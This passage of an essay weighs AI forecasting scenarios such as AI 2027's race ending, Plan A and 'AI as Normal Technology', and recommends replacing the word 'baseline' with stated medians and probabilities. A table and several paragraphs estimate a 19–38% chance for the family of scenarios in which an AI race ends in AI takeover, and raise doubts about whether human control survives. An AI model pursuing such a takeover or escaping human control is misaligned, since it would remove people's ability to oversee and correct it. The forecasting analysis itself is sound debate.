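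In Persuasion's 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan used software engineering as evidence. He said that AI now writes most of the code, but the number of software engineers is still growing. He divides the job roughly into thirds: deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes testing and taking responsibility for it. AI has shrunk the second part, and the other two have expanded. The interviewer, Yascha Mounk, asked whether this was just an early stage, since new companies built around AI might need much less human judgment. Electrification partly supports Mounk, because the big gains came once owners designed factories around electric power. According to the title of a June 2026 essay that Narayanan and Kapoor list in *At a glance*, AI hasn't replaced software engineers "and won't", which is a much firmer forecast than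 a median.

The biggest change concerns AI that improves itself. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said they had hardly discussed it because better AI designs can't remove obstacles in the outside world, though they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improving AI. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also report that in their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced.

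### What the critics accept

Several critics accept part of the forecast. The post *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether AI will make the labour market unrecognisable by 2035. It objects that AI might still change human life more than any earlier technology. It also argues that gradual early effects don't show that AI is continuous with past technologies. This is correct, because slow and fast transformations can look much the same in their early years.

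Radiology is a good example of slow change. Ethan Zuckerman writes in Prospect that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models but has 55% more radiologists than it did when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them. Zuckerman agrees with much of the argument but worries about the word "normal". A forum discussion, *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer*, also finds the phrase easy to misread, and a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, predicts "constructive misinterpretation". Many readers will take "normal" to mean that nothing much will happen, a problem similar to the one with "business as usual" in climate research.

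A more serious difficulty is that evidence from hospitals and offices is of little use for predicting what happens inside an AI company. In *AI 2027*, the intelligence explosion happens inside one company, which doesn't need doctors or lawyers to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI causes benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when they develop it. That is true of most products, but a company that uses AI to do its own research has already deployed it, with few of the obstacles that slow deployment in a hospital.

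Their guide also says that readers can accept the economic argument without accepting the safety argument. The expected course requires both claims to be true, so a reader can think each is more likely than not and still doubt that both are.

### Applying the tests

| Test | *AI 2027*, race ending | Plan A | AI as normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of "baseline" | Most likely path | None, since it is a recommendation | Median outcome, but also a default for comparison and a prescription |
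| Percentile | About the 28th for Lifland's superhuman coder, nearer the middle for Kokotajlo | Very late: superintelligence in 2040, against median dates for AGI of about 2029 (Kokotajlo) and 2033 (Lifland) | The 50th by description, without figures |
| Surprises | Few; the stolen model and the neuralese breakthrough both intensify the race | Smuggling and attempted cheating, but only good decisions by the US | No specific ones; military AI left out |
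| Likeliest failures | Delays change the dates, and a vote to slow down could change the ending | If the deal comes too late, the ending fails | Slow adoption survives faster AI progress, but human control may not |
| Probability of the family | 19–38% | 2–11% | No estimate |
| Opposite hopes | An AI enthusiast might accept the dates but not the ending | The authors don't claim the label | One critic accepts the labour forecast for 2035 but not the label |

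The race ending belongs to the family of scenarios in which a race at nearly full speed ends in an AI takeover. Five of Plan A's authors gave a race at that speed a 25–50% chance, and Lifland gave such a race a 75% chance of ending in takeover, so the family as a whole has about a 19–38% chance. The 2–11% for Plan A is the chance that governments carry it out and avoid a takeover. Both ranges rely on the group's own estimates, and a reader who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view of control would put the chance of the race ending far lower.

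The results for *AI 2027* are mixed, because its dates are early but its ending belongs to a family that the group considers fairly likely. A reader who trusts these estimates should take a race that ends in takeover seriously without expecting it by 2030. It would still be a mistake to call this family the outcome to expect, since even 38% is less than half.

*AI as Normal Technology* is compatible with many futures, so its family of scenarios is probably large, but it is too vague to place at a percentile. Narayanan and Kapoor could fix this by giving a median and an 80% interval for a few measurable quantities, such as the share of American working hours that involve generative AI in 2035.

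Plan A does badly as a forecast, but that is no criticism, since Alexander calls the scenario a wish list in Astral Codex Ten. Governments could still use it as a planning case. Its percentile hardly matters for that purpose. It is much more important to replace steps in the plan with the most likely ways they could fail, because officials need to know what to do if, for example, the deal comes late.

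It helps if people with opposite hopes agree that a storyline is the baseline, but this test isn't decisive. They may share a blind spot, as Shell's managers did, or one of them may reject a sound forecast because it is unwelcome. If everyone accepts the label but the storyline's main dates are at the 10th percentile, the percentile is the better guide.

### What to write instead of "baseline"

In most cases an author can replace the word with a more specific phrase, such as "our median path", "our most likely path", "what we expect without new laws" or "the case we use for planning". A sentence or two with the main probabilities would then prevent most misreadings. *AI 2027* could have opened like this in April 2025:

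> This story is set in 2027, which is our most likely year for AGI. Our median dates are later (2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland). The ending shows the kind of outcome we think most likely if events move this fast, but many of the details are guesses.

Plan A needs a different note, because readers have to know both how likely governments are to try it and how well it might work:

> This is what we recommend, not what we expect. Five of us give it a 3–15% chance of happening. If governments do attempt it, Lifland gives them a 72% chance of avoiding an AI takeover.

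For *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to supply the missing numbers:

> We expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if its capabilities grow quickly. Our median for the share of US working hours that involve generative AI in 2035 is __%, with an 80% interval from __% to __%. We do not cover military AI.

Authors can also state in advance what would make them stop calling a storyline the baseline. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise the assumptions behind slower scenarios if AI systems complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if more than half of AI research is substantially automated. The second condition would suit Narayanan and Kapoor particularly well, since they have said that self-improving AI would make them more likely to be wrong.
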